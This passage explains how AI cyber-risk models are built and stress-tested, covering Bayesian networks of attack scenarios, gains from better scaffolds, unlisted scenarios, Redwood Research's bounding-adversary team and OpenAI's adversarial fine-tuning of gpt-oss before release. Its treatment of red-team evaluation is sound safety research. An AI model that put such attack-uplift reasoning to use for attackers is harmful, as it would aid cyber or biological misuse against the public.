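The benchmark score is the natural place to add later gains to the nine cyber models. Each model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, in which the other factors follow from this score. Murray and colleagues point out that a modeller can fix the score or give it a distribution. In their main analysis, they fix it at two levels. One is the state of the art in 2025, when the best system solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. The other is a hypothetical system that reliably solves everything in both benchmarks.

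Neither level includes a term for what people will do with an AI model after its release. The score is also the hardest task an agent can solve in a single attempt, so it leaves out gains from repeated attempts.

A modeller could add later gains without asking the experts anything new. Suppose a scenario has an expected loss of $10 million a year at the lower capability level and $30 million at the higher one, and better scaffolds have a 34% chance of taking an AI model from the first to the second. The expected loss is then 0.66 × $10 million + 0.34 × $30 million, or $16.8 million a year.

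A full simulation would draw one value of *G*, work out the resulting score, read off every factor that depends on it, multiply them, and repeat this thousands of times. It should use the same draw for all the steps of an attack, because a better scaffold helps with many of them at once. Suppose an attack has five steps, and each has either a 50% or a 70% chance of success, both equally likely. If the simulation draws each step separately, the attack succeeds 7.8% of the time on average. If one draw decides all five, the attack succeeds 10% of the time.

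*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, notes that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, which is rarely justified. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might move together, and one with ten parameters has forty-five. Applying a shared gain to several parameters is one easy way to represent many of those links.

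The treatment of uncertainty has already distorted some results. AI at the 2025 level raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios but lowered it in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues think the loss fell partly because the simulated experts expected weak AI tools to hinder attackers. But these experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which removed rare, very large losses from the average.

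Jackson and colleagues also describe a second cyber model, another Bayesian network, which some of them designed to estimate whether a threat has crossed a level that governments should not tolerate. It includes defensive measures, which the nine models mostly leave out on the grounds that attackers adopt AI faster than defenders do. A scaffold that finds software flaws can also help the people who fix them, so a risk model that counts later gains only for attackers will overestimate the harm wherever defenders keep up. But a standard Bayesian network can't contain loops, so the second model could not show, for example, successful attacks attracting more attackers, who then build better scaffolds.

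Campos worked on both SaferAI's forecast of enhancement gains and the nine cyber models, but the main analysis of the cyber models does not use the forecast. This is understandable given how rough the forecast was.

### Scenarios that nobody listed

A wider distribution doesn't account for scenarios that the risk model leaves out. The uncertainty from these omissions is called completeness uncertainty. Nuclear engineers face it too, but they can list most of the ways a reactor's parts fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that listing failures this way does not work for AI systems, which have general abilities and operate in open-ended environments.

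New tools make the problem worse. Suppose a risk model includes a novice who follows an AI model's advice in their own laboratory. A year later, somebody connects the AI model to a company that runs experiments by remote control. The AI model's advice is no better than before, so its score in the listed scenario does not change. But people without a laboratory can now make attempts that the risk model does not include.

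Murray and colleagues discuss a related difficulty, using the example of inexperienced hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. If nobody attempts this today, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. The modeller has to supply an absolute number with no history to draw on. Murray and colleagues say their method does not work for entirely new kinds of attack, which need a different one. Their choice of scenarios adds to the problem, because they dropped combinations that looked unrealistic and kept only those where they expected AI to help. This makes sense for a first set of nine scenarios, but what looks realistic depends on the tools available at the time.

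One response is to add an allowance, *R* = Σ *A*ᵢ × *q*ᵢ(*c*) × *L*ᵢ + *U*, where *U* covers everything unlisted. Past incidents could suggest its size. If 16 of 20 serious incidents fit a listed scenario and 4 did not, the modeller might add 25% to the listed total. But Jackson and colleagues warn that incidents are reported selectively and that the records seldom show how much AI contributed. The worst events may also not have happened yet, and a percentage doesn't identify what to guard against.

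A better search for scenarios would leave less for *U* to cover. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and others in which assessors work systematically through a system's capabilities, knowledge, affordances and areas of impact, instead of starting from familiar attacks. Under that method, a connection to a remote laboratory counts as a new affordance, so the assessor would have to ask what it makes possible.

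### A stand-in for the attackers

To avoid estimating some of these quantities, Redwood Research proposes that the developer replace the attackers with a bounding adversary, a team at least as capable as any attacker it stands in for. If the team can't cause the harm with the AI model, the attackers presumably can't either. The developer then mainly has to compare the team's labour and skill with the attackers'. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger than the whole pool of lone terrorists and more skilled person for person.

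For now, this can replace the distribution of *G* with a tested bound. A published scaffold doesn't break the bound as long as the team keeps working, because the team can read the same research as the attackers. But one specialist with a scaffold built for a single kind of target could beat a larger team of generalists. The team also works on a task that the developer chose to represent the danger, so the bound covers harm from that scenario but not from ones nobody thought of. The developer could loosen this restriction by letting the team choose its own targets and tools.

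Retesting under current conditions covers new scenarios once the tools for them exist. Redwood suggests treating a changing deployment as a series of short, stable periods, with a fresh evaluation in each. If the evaluators also check which tools people have connected since the last test, they would add the remote laboratory to the list at the next round. An unlisted scenario could therefore go unnoticed for as long as the interval between tests.

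For an AI model on a developer's own servers, retesting by a strong team is the best of these options, because it replaces guesses with observations and the developer can still act on them. The allowance then has to cover only the time until the next test. This approach doesn't work well for open weights because, as Redwood concedes, no team can stand in for every researcher who may work on a public model. The developer therefore has to forecast the gains over the model's whole life before releasing the weights.

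Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI acted as the adversary and fine-tuned a copy of the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared this copy with o3 and with other open-weight models. They concluded that it might slightly increase the available biological capabilities without substantially advancing the frontier.

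This comparison with rivals should stay valid longer than the comparison with a threshold, because a new scaffold will usually work with the rival models too. It could still fail if the scaffold helps one model much more than another, as several scaffolds have on coding and command-line tasks. Small increases also accumulate. If ten successive open-weight releases each raised the risk by 10% over the last, the risk would end up 2.6 times as high, even though every developer could truthfully say that its own release had added little.
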